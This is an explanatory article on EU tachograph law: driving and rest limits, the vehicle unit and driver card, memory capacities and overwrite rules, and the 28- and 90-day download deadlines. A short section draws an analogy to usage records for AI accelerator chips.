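# Tachograph memory limits and download intervals in the EU, and what they suggest for AI chip usage records

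## What is a tachograph, and why does the law want its records?

A tachograph is a device in a lorry or coach that records the vehicle's movement and its drivers' activities. European Union law requires one in most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and in most vehicles built to carry more than nine people, including the driver. Inspectors use the records to check whether drivers have kept to the legal limits on driving time and rested enough. Modern tachographs are digital and have a fixed amount of memory. When it fills up, new records replace the oldest, so the company that operates the vehicle must copy the data out at set intervals and keep the copies for at least a year.

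### The limits on driving and rest

The basic limits come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), which legislators have since amended. Its stated aims are fairer competition in inland transport, better working conditions and safer roads. The European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*, an official guide for drivers, gives the current figures:

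- Driving in one day: 9 hours, or 10 hours at most twice a week.
- Driving in one week: 56 hours.
- Driving in two consecutive weeks: 90 hours.
- Breaks: 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, which the driver may split into 15 minutes and then 30.
- Daily rest: 11 hours in every 24, which the driver may cut to 9 hours up to three times between two weekly rests.
- Weekly rest: 45 hours after six days, which the driver may cut to as little as 24 hours every second week. The driver must then make up the missing hours in one block before the end of the third week that follows.

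The rules have some exceptions. For instance, a driver may exceed the driving limit by an hour to get home for a weekly rest, and a coach driver on a trip abroad may sometimes work twelve days in a row.

An officer who stops a lorry can see who is driving and perhaps how tired that person looks, but most of the legal limits concern totals over days or weeks. A driver might drive nine hours on four days of one week and ten hours on two more, for a legal total of 56 hours, and then eight hours on each of five days the next week, which is also legal. The two-week total is 96 hours, six more than the law allows, but an officer with records for only one of the weeks will find nothing wrong. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2006 that experience had shown the two-week limit could be enforced only if roadside checks covered the whole two weeks. The weekly rest rule covers an even longer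 period, because a driver who shortens a rest in one week has until the end of the third week after that to make up the hours.

The law relies on an instrument that neither the driver nor the company should be able to alter, rather than on the driver's word, because both can gain from longer hours. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2135/98* (1998) attributed rule-breaking by some drivers to economic pressure and competition in the trade, and described fraud as unfair to drivers who obey. The 2006 regulation forbids pay by distance or load if it would endanger road safety or encourage drivers to break the rules. It also makes the company liable for its drivers' infringements, even those committed in another country, which gives the company a reason to supervise its drivers but may also give it a reason to hide what they did.

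### The parts of a digital tachograph

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) now governs the device itself. It divides the tachograph into a motion sensor and a vehicle unit, and drivers and officials use both with smart cards.

The motion sensor connects to the gearbox and sends the vehicle unit a signal of speed or distance. Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install the sensor, and they must seal the connection, because someone who could interrupt the signal could make a moving lorry look parked.

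The vehicle unit is the main part of the tachograph and is fixed in the vehicle. It contains a processor, a memory, a clock, a printer, a display and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver. It records speed and distance, the driver's identity and activity, and the dates of calibrations and repairs. Smart models also record the vehicle's position at certain points. The unit also logs abnormal operations, which the regulation defines as "events" if they may result from attempted fraud and "faults" if they may result from a breakdown. Driving without a valid card is an event.

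The tachograph distinguishes four activities: driving, other work, availability (waiting for instructions, for example) and rest. Specifications adopted by the Council of the European Union in 1998 require the device to record driving automatically whenever the vehicle moves. The driver uses a selector, where necessary, to distinguish the other three. A tachograph that works properly therefore records driving reliably, but its records of the other activities depend on the driver. If a driver unloads pallets with the selector set to "rest", the tachograph records that work as rest, and the motion sensor cannot correct the record.

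The driver card is a personal smart card on which the tachograph stores one driver's activities, whichever lorry they drive. A driver may hold only one valid card. The vehicle unit records the same working day, but its memory covers a single lorry and everyone who drives it. If a driver changes vehicles during a fortnight, the card is the only place where an officer at the roadside can find all the driving time that counts towards the 90-hour limit.

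Three other kinds of card exist, and each gives its holder different rights. The table combines the definitions in the 2014 regulation with an early question-and-answer page from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre.

| Card | Holder | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One driver | Identifies the driver and stores that driver's activities; gives no right to download the vehicle unit's memory |
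| Company card | The transport company | Display, printing and download of the vehicle unit data that this company has locked |
| Control card | Police and other inspection bodies | All data in the vehicle unit and on driver cards, for reading, printing and download |
| Workshop card | Approved fitters, workshops and manufacturers | Activation, testing and calibration of the tachograph, and download from it |

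The company card's "lock" matters when a lorry changes owners or is hired out. A company uses its card to lock the records from its own period of use, and the next operator's card cannot open them. The control card overrides these locks. Someone without a card can still display or print some data, but according to the JRC, the device then blanks out names and card numbers.

### From paper discs to satellite positions

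The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, introduced recording equipment with a 1970 regulation. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) replaced it and governed the paper era. Each working day, the driver put a paper disc, called a "record sheet", into the instrument, which marked a continuous trace on it. The driver also wrote their name, the places where the day began and ended, and the odometer readings on the sheet. The company had to keep the sheets in good order for at least a year and hand them over to any authorised inspector who asked.

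Memory was hardly a problem under this arrangement. At the end of the day the driver replaced the used disc with a blank one, and the company kept the used paper discs at its premises. The duty to keep records for a year therefore predates digital memory.

Roadside checks were the weak point. A driver had to carry only the sheets for the current week and for the last day of driving in the week before, so an officer usually could not add up two weeks of driving. The Council of the European Union cited this difficulty, along with fraud, when it decided in 1998 to switch to digital tachographs. It wanted an electronic memory in the vehicle and a personal card for the driver, which together would give an "indisputable record" of the driver's last few days and the vehicle's last several months. Member states had to ensure that the data would remain available for at least 365 days. Before any model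 could go on sale, experts who knew current tampering techniques were to test whether the whole system could resist them.

The change took eight years. The 1998 regulation tied the starting date to technical specifications that did not yet exist, and the Commission adopted those only in 2002. New vehicles had to carry a digital tachograph from 1 May 2006. Owners of older vehicles did not have to replace their paper tachographs, so many companies ran both kinds for years.

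Later generations came faster. "Smart" tachographs first became mandatory on 15 June 2019, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), a non-binding guide for inspectors that CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants wrote for the Commission. These tachographs have a satellite receiver and record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. They also have a short-range radio, which lets an officer with the right reader pick up warning signs from a passing lorry, such as a recent power interruption. Officers can use the radio message only to choose which lorries to stop, and under the 2014 regulation it can never lead to an automatic fine.

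Smart tachograph version 2 became mandatory in newly registered vehicles on 21 August 2023. It records every border crossing, and the vehicle's position when the driver reports loading or unloading. Previously, drivers had to pull over at the border and enter the country code by hand, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Which vehicles must be fitted with a smart tachograph*. Version 2 can also check that a satellite signal is authentic, but the first units were installed without this function because Europe's Galileo satellite system did not yet offer the service.

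This time the law applied to older vehicles too. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, lorries and coaches in international transport had to replace a paper or first-generation digital tachograph with a version 2 smart tachograph by 31 December 2024. Those with a version 1 smart tachograph had until 18 August 2025. Vehicles that never leave their own country can keep their old equipment, so devices of very different ages remain in use.

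The latest extension, on 1 July 2026, added vans of more than 2.5 and up to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders or do temporary domestic work in another country ("cabotage"). CORTE's *HOW TO assess the obligation to fit a tachograph in LCVs* (2026), guidance from an association of road transport enforcement bodies, lists six conditions that a van must meet before the duty applies. The duty does not cover a van that works only within its country of registration. It also does not cover a van that carries its owner's own goods if driving is not the driver's main activity, such as a plumber's van taking tools and pipes to a job abroad.

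### Rolling memory, hashes and signatures

A rolling memory has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. The JRC describes the vehicle unit's memory this way and warns that earlier data are lost unless someone has copied them first. In early digital tachographs with average use, new records began replacing old ones after about a year in the vehicle unit and about a month on the driver card.

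This copying is called a download. In the 2014 regulation, the European Parliament and Council define it as copying data files together with their digital signature, without altering or deleting anything in the original store. A download therefore frees no space. Both the device and the company hold the record until the device overwrites its version, after which the company's copy may be the only one left. An inspector then has to rely on a file kept by the company under inspection, and uses hashes and signatures to check that it hasn't been altered.

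A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change, such as one minute of driving turned into rest, gives a different one. Someone who has kept the hash can later check whether the file has changed, but cannot use the hash to rebuild a lost file.

A digital signature is a code that a device makes from a file, normally from its hash, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device produced the file and whether anybody has altered it since. The signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. If a manipulated sensor signals that a moving lorry is standing still, the vehicle unit will sign that false record too.

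### The same problem in AI chips

Some AI governance researchers would like similar records from accelerators, the specialised chips, such as data-centre GPUs, used to train and run AI models. A government that wanted to limit very large training runs, or to check what developers report about them, would face the same difficulty as a roadside officer. Inspectors visiting a data centre can learn little about what the chips computed last month, and the size of a training run is a total over many chips and many weeks. They could work out that total afterwards from usage records, which store what each accelerator did in a given period. A record might list the number of operations the chip performed, or it might accompany a weight snapshot, a copy of the part of the model that the chip held in memory at one moment. But an accelerator cannot store years of such detail, just as a vehicle unit cannot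 store records of a lorry's whole working life, so any record-keeping scheme must settle where the records go when the device is full.

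## How much can the vehicle unit and the driver card hold?

How soon a tachograph runs out of memory depends on how much activity it records. The same memory may hold more than two years of records from a lorry with one driver, but only a few months from a delivery lorry that several people share. Annex IC of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), the technical rulebook for smart tachographs, therefore sets the minimum memory size in days of average activity instead of bytes.

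### A year of average activity

The vehicle unit must be able to hold driver activity data for at least 365 days. The annex defines the average day in a vehicle as at least six drivers or co-drivers, six cycles of inserting and withdrawing a card, and 256 activity changes. Over 365 days, that makes 2,190 card sessions and 93,440 activity changes.

The unit records an activity change whenever a driver or co-driver switches activity, someone inserts or withdraws a card, or a second driver joins or leaves. It adds no activity records between changes, so a driver who drives for four hours without stopping adds only one. A driver who unloads at 20 shops adds at least 40, because each stop involves a change from driving to work and another back to driving.

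Six drivers a day is a generous allowance for a long-distance lorry. The European Commission assumed 93 changes a day per driver in the rules for older driver cards. At that rate, a lorry with a single driver would take about 1,005 days, or two and three-quarter years, to reach 93,440 changes.

### Two bytes for each change

The memory needed for all this is small. The data dictionary, an appendix in which the European Commission sets out the format of every record, fits an activity change into two bytes, or 16 bits:

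| Bits | What they record |
|---|---|
| 1 | Which card slot: driver or co-driver |
| 1 | Whether the driver is alone or part of a crew |
| 1 | Whether a card is in the slot |
| 2 | The activity: rest, availability, other work or driving |
| 11 | The time, in minutes since midnight |

Suppose a driver working alone, with a card in the driver slot, sets off at 8.30 am. The first three bits are all 0, the code for driving is 11, and 8.30 is minute 510, which is 00111111110 in binary. The whole record is 0001100111111110. Eleven bits are enough for the time because they can count to 2,047 and a day has 1,440 minutes. The date is stored separately. On a driver card, for example, the tachograph writes the date once for each day and lists that day's changes after it.

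A year of average activity therefore takes 93,440 × 2 = 186,880 bytes, or about 187 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. The vehicle unit needs more memory than this because it also stores names, card numbers, positions and other data.

Recording only the changes saves a lot of space. If the unit recorded the state of both slots every minute, it would make 2,880 entries a day and more than a million a year, about 11 times as many as it does by recording changes. However, recording only changes means that the memory doesn't cover a fixed length of time.

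### When a vehicle is busier than the average

For a vehicle unit with exactly the minimum memory, the number of days it can cover is 93,440 divided by the number of activity changes per day:

| Activity changes per day | Days covered |
|---|---|
| 128 | 730 |
| 256 (the legal average) | 365 |
| 512 | 182 |
| 1,024 | 91 |
| 2,880 (one a minute in both slots) | 32 |

The last row is a theoretical extreme, but a vehicle with twice the average activity is more plausible, and its memory covers only half a year. The manufacturer still meets the requirement, because the legal "365 days" are days of average activity. The company's download deadline is set in calendar days, so a busy vehicle leaves less time to make up for a late download.

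A driver could in theory overwrite old records by moving the activity selector back and forth while parked. Even at one change a minute in one slot, around the clock, replacing the whole store would take 65 days, and the tachograph would record every change.

Storage for other kinds of record may also fill sooner than storage for activity changes. The driver's name and card number are stored in the card session record, not in the two-byte activity record. If drivers sharing a vehicle insert and withdraw their cards 12 times a day, space for 2,190 sessions fills in about six months. A vehicle unit with no spare capacity might then still show when the vehicle moved seven months ago, but not the driver's name.

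### Records with other limits

The European Commission set a separate limit for each kind of data, some in days and others in number of records.

| Record in the vehicle unit | Minimum that it must keep |
|---|---|
| Card sessions | 365 average days (2,190 sessions) |
| Activity changes | 365 average days (93,440 changes) |
| Vehicle positions | 365 average days (6,570 positions) |
| Odometer reading at midnight | 365 calendar days |
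| Speed at every second | The last 24 hours of movement |
| Calibrations | The 20 most recent, plus certain early ones |
| Clock adjustments outside a regular calibration | The most recent and the 5 largest |
| Inspections by officials | The 20 most recent |
| Company locks | The 255 most recent |
| Downloads by a company or workshop | The most recent only |

Detailed speed data is kept for by far the shortest time. The 24 hours count only time when the vehicle is moving, so they cover less than three working days for a lorry that drives nine hours a day, and about a day and a third for one with two drivers that drives 18 hours a day.

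The period is so short because speed readings need a lot of memory. One reading per second for 24 hours makes 86,400 values, which at one byte each take up 86 kilobytes, almost half as much as a whole year of activity changes. A year of speed readings from a lorry driven nine hours a day on 250 days would need about 8 megabytes. The European Commission also noted that these data may be unnecessary for checking driving and rest times, though they can help in investigating accidents.

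Positions are recorded much less often. The annex assumes 18 a day: six where a working day begins, six after three hours of accumulated driving, and six where a working day ends. The tachograph stores each one to a tenth of a minute of latitude and longitude. A tenth of a minute of latitude is about 185 metres, so the record can place a lorry in a particular industrial estate but perhaps not at a particular loading bay. If there is no satellite signal, the tachograph uses the last position it had and the time of that position.

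Calibrations are rare. A lorry that visited a workshop once a year would take 20 years to fill the vehicle unit's list of 20. If a workshop calibrates the tachograph several times in one day, the unit keeps only the first and last of that day, so a single visit can't fill the list. The unit also permanently keeps the settings from its activation and first calibration.

The limit of 255 company locks could matter for hire vehicles. It is ample for a lorry that changes hands every few years, but a lorry with a new hirer every day would reach it in less than nine months. Once a lock drops off the list, the vehicle unit treats the data under it as unlocked, so a later operator could read an earlier one's records.

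The unit stores a record of only the most recent download by a company or workshop. An inspector can see when someone last copied the data and whose card they used, but can't tell whether the company made earlier downloads on time. The company card keeps a separate log of the vehicles its holder has downloaded and the periods covered.

### How serious events survive a flood of trivial ones

Events and faults can be very frequent. A loose wire, for example, may interrupt the power dozens of times a day. If the vehicle unit kept only the latest few records, a driver could cut the power for four hours to hide a journey, then switch it off and on ten times to overwrite the record of the long interruption.

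The European Commission guarded against this with several storage rules:

| What the vehicle unit keeps | Events to which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| The longest on each of the last 10 days with such an event, plus the 5 longest in the past 365 days | Driving without an appropriate card; power interruption; missing satellite position; motion data error; conflict between the motion sensor and other evidence of movement; communication errors with the satellite receiver or the roadside radio |
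| The most serious on each of the last 10 days with such an event, plus the 5 most serious in the past 365 days | Speeding; disagreement between the tachograph's clock and satellite time |
| The last on each of the last 10 days with such an event | Inserting a card while driving |
| The 10 most recent | Inserting an invalid card; conflict between two cards; a card session not closed correctly; attempted security breach |

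The "last 10 days" are the last 10 days on which that kind of event occurred. They cover only ten calendar days if the power fails every day, but most of a year if it fails once a month.

Under these rules, the driver's four-hour power cut is much harder to hide. Shorter interruptions later that day don't displace it, because the unit keeps the day's longest. After interruptions on ten later days, it drops off the daily list but stays on the list of the five longest in the past year. To push it off that list before the year is up, the driver would have to cause five longer interruptions, which would look worse to an inspector than the original.

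For most kinds of event, the unit also stores how many similar events happened on the same day. An inspector who finds a single record of a two-minute power cut with a count of 60 can tell that the power was cut repeatedly that day. Each record also has a code for why it was kept, such as "one of the 5 longest events over the last 365 days".

The rule uses a measurable test of seriousness for two kinds of event, speeding and clock disagreements. Speeding means more than 60 seconds above the limit set for the vehicle's speed limiter, and the most serious event is the one with the highest average speed. The most serious clock disagreement is the one with the largest time difference. The unit also keeps the first speeding event after the latest calibration, which shows how soon after a workshop visit the speeding began.

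This protection doesn't cover the events in the last row of the table, which have no measure of length or seriousness, so ten new ones replace all the old ones. Attempted security breaches are in this group, but the unit keeps ten of each type, so repeated attempts of one type can't erase the records of another. The rules for faults are similar. The unit keeps the ten most recent driver card faults, the ten most recent equipment faults of each type, and the first equipment fault after the last calibration.

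These lists also don't reliably show how often something happened over a whole year. If a driver cuts the power for several hours on 40 days, the unit may keep details of at most about 15 of those occasions. Other data sometimes make up for this. For example, the unit also records driving without a card among its activity changes, so an inspector can add up all such driving for as long as the activity data last, even after most of the individual events are gone.

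### What fits on a driver card

The driver card holds much less data than the vehicle unit. Its capacity is also defined as a number of days at an assumed level of activity, but the average is for one driver. According to the European Commission, first-generation cards and cards for version 1 smart tachographs must hold at least 28 days at 93 activity changes a day. An amendment, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1228, doubled the period to 56 days for version 2 cards and raised the assumed activity to 117 changes a day.

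| | First generation | Smart version 1 | Smart version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of average activity | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| Activity changes per day | 93 | 93 | 117 |
| Total activity changes | 2,604 | 2,604 | 6,552 |
| Bytes for those changes | 5,208 | 5,208 | 13,104 |

The new card holds two and a half times as many changes as the minimum required of older cards. A driver who makes 93 changes a day could fit about 70 days on it. A driver who makes twice as many changes would get 35 days, compared with 14 on an older card.

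The larger card is linked to a 2020 European Union decision that officers at roadside checks should be able to check the day of the inspection and the 56 days before it. An older card with the minimum capacity could cover those 57 days only if the driver averaged no more than 46 activity changes a day.

A day takes up no space on the card if the driver neither uses the card nor makes manual entries for that day. If a driver works five days a week and leaves the weekends blank, 28 days of records may therefore reach back more than five weeks. If the driver enters the weekend rest by hand, the card stores those days too, but each needs only a few activity changes.

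Other lists on the card have their own limits. Older cards must have room for at least 84 periods of vehicle use, or three a day for 28 days. A driver who moves between six vehicles a day would fill that list in two weeks, and the card would then lose the earlier vehicles' registration numbers before the driving times. Version 1 smart cards have room for at least 252 positions recorded after three hours of accumulated driving, while first-generation cards store no positions.

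The card's event list lacks the protection that the vehicle unit has. These older cards keep the six most recent events of each type and the 12 most recent faults of each type, so six brief power cuts would push an earlier, long one off the card. An officer looking for it would need to check the vehicle unit of the lorry where it happened.

Drivers can enter activities by hand for times when the card was not in a tachograph, such as a morning of work in the warehouse. The tachograph writes these entries only to the card, because the European Commission excluded them from the vehicle unit's own memory. If they disappear from the card before anyone downloads it, the vehicle unit can't replace them.

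### How new records replace old ones

The driver card's space for activity data works like a loop. The tachograph writes each new day after the previous one until it reaches the end of the space, then continues from the beginning, overwriting the oldest day. If it reaches the end partway through a record, it writes the rest of that record at the beginning.

The card stores two pointers, one to the oldest complete day and one to the newest. Under the European Commission's data dictionary, the tachograph must move the first pointer to the next complete day before it overwrites any part of the oldest one. The overwritten day then stops counting as a complete record, even if some of its data are still on the card, so the card loses its history one day at a time.

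Each day's record also has a number, which goes up by one for every day the driver uses the card, so anyone reading the records can check for gaps. If the numbers run 411, 412 and 414, record 413 is missing, but if the history starts at 411, the card may just have overwritten the older records.

The annex makes no exception for data the company hasn't yet downloaded. If a tachograph stopped recording when full, it would keep the old records but miss whatever the driver did next, so a company could benefit from letting the memory fill up.

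The vehicle unit must keep its data through a power cut of up to 12 months, at least under the conditions of the approval tests, so parking the vehicle for a long time should not erase the data. The company can also check how far back the memory goes instead of relying on averages. Each download starts with an overview that includes the oldest and newest dates available, according to the European Commission's download protocol. The person doing the download can then request activity data for particular days, but must request the detailed speed data separately.

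In 2020, the European Parliament and Council added a more general requirement that tachographs and their cards have enough memory for all the data required by the 2014 regulation. The same amendment added positions at border crossings and at each loading or unloading to the required data, so a memory designed for the old list might have been too small. The amendment does not specify how many days or bytes the memory must hold. The regulation leaves such details to the European Commission, whose rules still let both the vehicle unit and the driver card overwrite their oldest records.

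## How often must the data be copied, and by whom?

The vehicle unit and the driver card both overwrite their oldest records when their memory is full, so the company has to copy those records first. EU law requires it to copy data from the vehicle unit within 90 days and from the driver card within 28 days, or sooner if data would otherwise be lost.

### The deadlines and the duty to lose nothing

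Article 10(5)(a)(i) of the 2006 regulation on driving and rest times requires a company to download data as often as its member state stipulates, and more often if the downloads would otherwise miss some of its activities. The European Parliament and Council left it to the European Commission to set the longest interval that a member state could allow.

The European Commission did so four years later in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010), which has applied since 30 September 2010 and sets the limits of 90 and 28 days. These are maximums, so a member state may set shorter intervals.

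The limits apply to everything the tachograph records except detailed speed data. Without this exception, companies would have to download every few days, because the vehicle unit keeps speed readings for only the last 24 hours of movement.

The same regulation requires companies to download "in such a way that no data is lost". A busy driver or vehicle may fill the memory before the fixed deadline, so meeting the deadline isn't always enough. A company that downloads a card on day 28 has still broken the rule if the card has already overwritten data that hadn't been downloaded.

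The condition is very strict if read literally. An older driver card keeps only the six most recent events of each type, so if a loose wire interrupted the power seven times in one morning, the company would lose a record. The regulation makes no exception for these short lists.

### The memory margin

The memory margin shows how much slack a company has. It is the time span the memory holds, divided by the download interval.

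| Device | Days of average activity it must hold | Longest download interval | Memory margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle unit | 365 | 90 days | 4.1 |
| Older driver card | 28 | 28 days | 1.0 |
| Driver card for smart tachograph version 2 | 56 | 28 days | 2.0 |

With a margin of about 4, a company can miss several downloads without losing data. If it missed the vehicle unit downloads due on days 90, 180 and 270, a download on day 360 would still recover the whole period, with five days to spare. An inspector could still see what the drivers did, although the company would have broken the law three times.

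An older card has no such margin. If a driver has an average amount of activity every day, a download on day 29 is too late to capture the first day's records. But a driver who works five days a week and records nothing at weekends uses only 20 days of memory in four weeks, which raises the margin to 1.4.

More activity lowers the margin. At four times the average activity, a vehicle unit with the minimum memory has a margin of barely 1, which leaves the company one day to spare.

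### A driver who fills the card early

A driver who delivers to 60 addresses a day, from Monday to Saturday, makes 130 activity changes a day if each stop takes two and breaks and the start and end of the day add ten. An older card with room for 2,604 changes can hold 2,604 ÷ 130 = 20 days of this work.

If the company downloads the card on a Sunday and the driver starts again on Monday, the twentieth working day is the Tuesday of the fourth week, which is day 23. On Wednesday, the tachograph starts to overwrite the first Monday's record. If the company waits until day 28, the driver will have worked 24 days and the card will have lost the first four days' records.

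The company must therefore download the card by the end of day 23. The vehicle unit should still have the driving times from those four days, but not activities the driver entered by hand. A version 2 card would avoid the problem because it can hold 50 such days.

If the same driver worked only from Monday to Friday, the older card would be full on the fourth Friday and would not overwrite anything until the following Monday, day 29, so a download on day 28 would be just in time. To tell whether the ordinary deadline is safe, a company needs to know how many days a week the driver works as well as the number of stops.

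### Which days count?

The articles of the 2010 regulation give the limits as 90 and 28 days, but the European Commission wrote in the preamble that only days with recorded activity should count. Taken literally, this gives companies much more time. A driver who works Monday to Friday would reach 28 active days on calendar day 38, and a lorry used five days a week would reach 90 active days on calendar day 124.

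A literal count of active days would suit the driver card's memory, since blank days take up no space. But companies would have to keep a separate count for every driver and vehicle. It is also unclear what counts as an active day, because the tachograph records rest as one of its four activities. A weekend might count if the driver entered it as rest by hand, but not if it was left blank.

German authorities use the preamble only to decide when the period starts. According to SGD Süd's *Leitfaden Sozialvorschriften Strasse* (2023), guidance from a regional authority in Rhineland-Palatinate, a new 28-day period begins when the card next records something after a download, and every calendar day counts from then on. A company doesn't have to keep downloading the card of a driver on long-term leave. For the vehicle unit, the guidance likewise allows 90 calendar days after a recorded event.

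British law defines the start and end of each period in more detail. The rules for driver cards, in section 97E of the Transport Act 1968, work much like the German ones. The 28 days start on the first day the driver drives for the company after the last download. Under section 97D, the 90 days for vehicle units normally start on the day after the last download, even if the vehicle is parked. The only exception is when the company doesn't use the vehicle at all during those 90 days, in which case a new period starts on the day it next uses the vehicle.

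Suppose a company downloads a vehicle unit on 1 March, parks the lorry so that it records nothing, and then uses it five days a week from 1 May:

| Way of counting | Next download due |
|---|---|
| British law | 30 May |
| German guidance | 30 July |
| Only days with activity | Around the start of September |

The British rule can produce odd results. If the lorry first leaves the yard on 30 May, the last day of the period, the company must download the data that same day, but if it first leaves on 31 May, the company has until 28 August. Still, an inspector can work out the British deadline from the date of the last download and the dates of use, without deciding what counts as activity.

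### Before 2010, each country chose its own interval

The 2006 regulation let member states choose the intervals until the Commission set a maximum. The Department for Transport's *Tachographs* (2007), a British consultation paper, lists the rules in 18 other European countries. Ten required a card download every 28 days, and thirteen required a vehicle unit download about every three months, so the later EU limits were close to what most countries already did. Intervals elsewhere varied widely, as this selection shows. The margins assume that a card holds 28 days of records and a vehicle unit holds 365.

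| Country | Card interval | Card margin | Vehicle unit interval | Vehicle unit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 week | 4 | 3 months | 4 |
| Hungary | 2 weeks | 2 | 3 months | 4 |
| Norway | 3 weeks | 1.3 | 1 month | 12 |
| Germany | 28 days | 1 | 3 months | 4 |
| Malta | 28 days | 1 | 6 months | 2 |
| Spain | 31 days | 0.9 | 3 months | 4 |
| Sweden | As often as needed | – | As often as needed | – |

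Spain's interval for downloading driver cards was longer than the period an average card could cover if the driver used it every day. Sweden set no fixed interval and made companies responsible for preventing data loss.

Britain considered a system like Sweden's, in which each company would choose its own interval and explain it in a written policy. The Department for Transport thought this might cost companies more than a fixed rule, because inspectors would need a consistent way to audit the policies. It also considered requiring a card download every 14 days, with no separate duty to prevent overwriting. The department believed this would prevent any loss of data, but a driver with more than 186 activity changes a day would fill an older card even in 14 days. The department also expected the shorter interval to burden many companies that didn't need it.

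The department preferred to require downloads every 28 days for cards and every 56 days for vehicle units, or earlier if the device was about to overwrite data. It gave the example of a driver with many deliveries, whose card might need a download every 20 days.

The 56-day limit was based on the time needed to prosecute, not on memory, since a vehicle unit could easily hold the data for longer. Prosecutors had to bring a case within five months of the offence, and the police or the vehicle inspectorate needed two to three months to prepare one. The department therefore wanted inspectors to have data no more than about two months old.

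### Britain's move to 90 days

Britain introduced the 56-day limit in 2008 and replaced it with the EU maximum of 90 days on 6 April 2015. The government regarded the 56-day limit as an unnecessary addition to EU rules. The shorter limit was a particular problem for companies with lorries or coaches abroad for more than eight weeks, which had to find a way to download the data during the trip.

The financial benefit was small. In *Extension to maximum tachograph downloading period* (2014), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the British government's cost estimates, accepted the government's estimate that businesses would save £0.93 million a year. The saving averaged one hour of download time a year for each affected operator and came only from vehicles maintained every 9 to 13 weeks. Most vehicles with more frequent maintenance already had their data downloaded at those visits.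 The estimate left out the cost of driving to a download site because the government had too little data on it.

A company that downloaded the data only when it serviced a lorry, at the longest permitted interval of thirteen weeks (91 days), would miss the download deadline by a day.

The change met some opposition in the House of Lords, according to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment) (Downloading of Data) Regulations 2015* (2015). Lord Rosser, for the Labour opposition, asked whether companies that broke the rules would gain another 34 days before anyone noticed. He pointed out that the DVSA, the enforcement agency, had warned that a longer interval could make it harder to gather evidence within the six months allowed for prosecution. He also asked why the government didn't limit the change to companies with vehicles abroad.

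The transport minister, Baroness Kramer, replied that inspectors could demand the data at any time and read both the card and the vehicle unit at the roadside. She described the card, still subject to the 28-day limit, as the main evidence of drivers' hours and the vehicle unit as a cross-check. She said follow-up discussions suggested that the DVSA saw its power to demand data as the important safeguard. She also noted that France, Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy had 90-day limits.

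The memory margin supports part of this reply. Lengthening the interval from 56 to 90 days lowered the vehicle unit's margin from 6.5 to 4.1, so the older records would normally still be there when an inspector asked. But inspectors have to know which company to ask, and Rosser worried about offences that nobody suspected. If the company first copies the data on day 90, only about three of the six months remain to find the offence and prepare the case. When asked about a narrower exception, Kramer said that people had been able to suggest alternatives during the consultation and that most companies downloaded more often anyway.

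### Events that require an extra download

Companies can also lose data without overwriting it, for example when they sell a lorry or a driver leaves with the card. The two EU provisions do not list such events, which fall under the general duty to lose no data. British law is more specific. Section 97D covers the vehicle unit, and *On the cards* (2008), a guide to the new rules in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, explains the matching duties for driver cards and the powers of inspectors.

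| Event | What the company must download, and when | Law |
|---|---|---|
| The company hands control of the vehicle to someone else | Vehicle unit, immediately before | Transport Act 1968, section 97D |
| The company permanently removes the vehicle unit from service | Vehicle unit, without delay | Section 97D |
| The vehicle unit malfunctions | Vehicle unit, without delay | Section 97D |
| A driver stops working for the company | Driver card, immediately before | Section 97E |
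| The driver card malfunctions or suffers damage | Driver card, without delay | Section 97E |
| The company gives up a vehicle that is its only means of reading the card | Driver card, immediately before | Section 97E |
| The device is likely to overwrite data soon | The device concerned, without delay | Sections 97D and 97E; in the EU, Article 10(5)(a)(i) and Regulation 581/2010 |
| An enforcement officer asks for a download | The device the officer names, without delay | Section 97F |

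The duty to download data from a faulty device does not apply if the fault makes downloading impossible. For a broken vehicle unit, the company can ask an approved workshop to try the download. If the workshop cannot do it either, it must issue a "certificate of undownloadability", which the company shows to inspectors in place of the data, according to the Department for Transport.

Hire vehicles need special rules because the company that uses one soon loses access to it. Germany's driver regulation, the *Verordnung zur Durchführung des Fahrpersonalgesetzes* (2005, as published by the state labour inspectorate Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg), requires the hirer to use its company card at the start and end of the hire to secure the data on its own journeys. If this isn't possible during a hire of up to 24 hours, or in other justified cases, printouts at the start and end are enough. The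 rental firm must also pass on any data about those journeys that the hirer can't reach directly. It must do so on request, within 90 days of the start of the hire or the last transfer, and again when the hire ends.

### Who does the copying?

The company is responsible for copying the data, but it can pay someone else to do the work. The Department for Transport expected some small firms to use an outside bureau to download, store and analyse the data. The company would still be liable if the bureau missed a deadline. Drivers have to cooperate too. In Germany, for example, a driver must hand over the card so that the company can download its data.

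Downloading every 28 days means about 13 downloads a year for each driver, and downloading every 90 days means about four for each vehicle. In 2007, the department estimated that about 450,000 drivers in the UK were subject to the EU rules. If they all used digital tachographs throughout the year, their companies would need to make nearly six million card downloads a year.

IoTA's *New tachograph regulations for light commercial vehicles (LCVs) from July 2026* (2026) warned that many British van operators affected by the latest extension had never had to manage drivers' hours.

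### Remote downloading

The basic methods require someone to be at the vehicle or to have the card in hand. The European Commission's *Data Downloading Protocols* (2016), the technical rules for these transfers, provide for equipment connected to the vehicle unit and for separate card readers. The connected equipment can also read a card inserted in the vehicle unit.

To download data remotely, a company leaves a communication device connected to the vehicle unit, and the device sends the files over a mobile network. The company card can stay in a reader at the office, and the tachograph checks it over the same connection. The lorry no longer has to return to base for a download, which removes much of the difficulty British companies had with long trips abroad.

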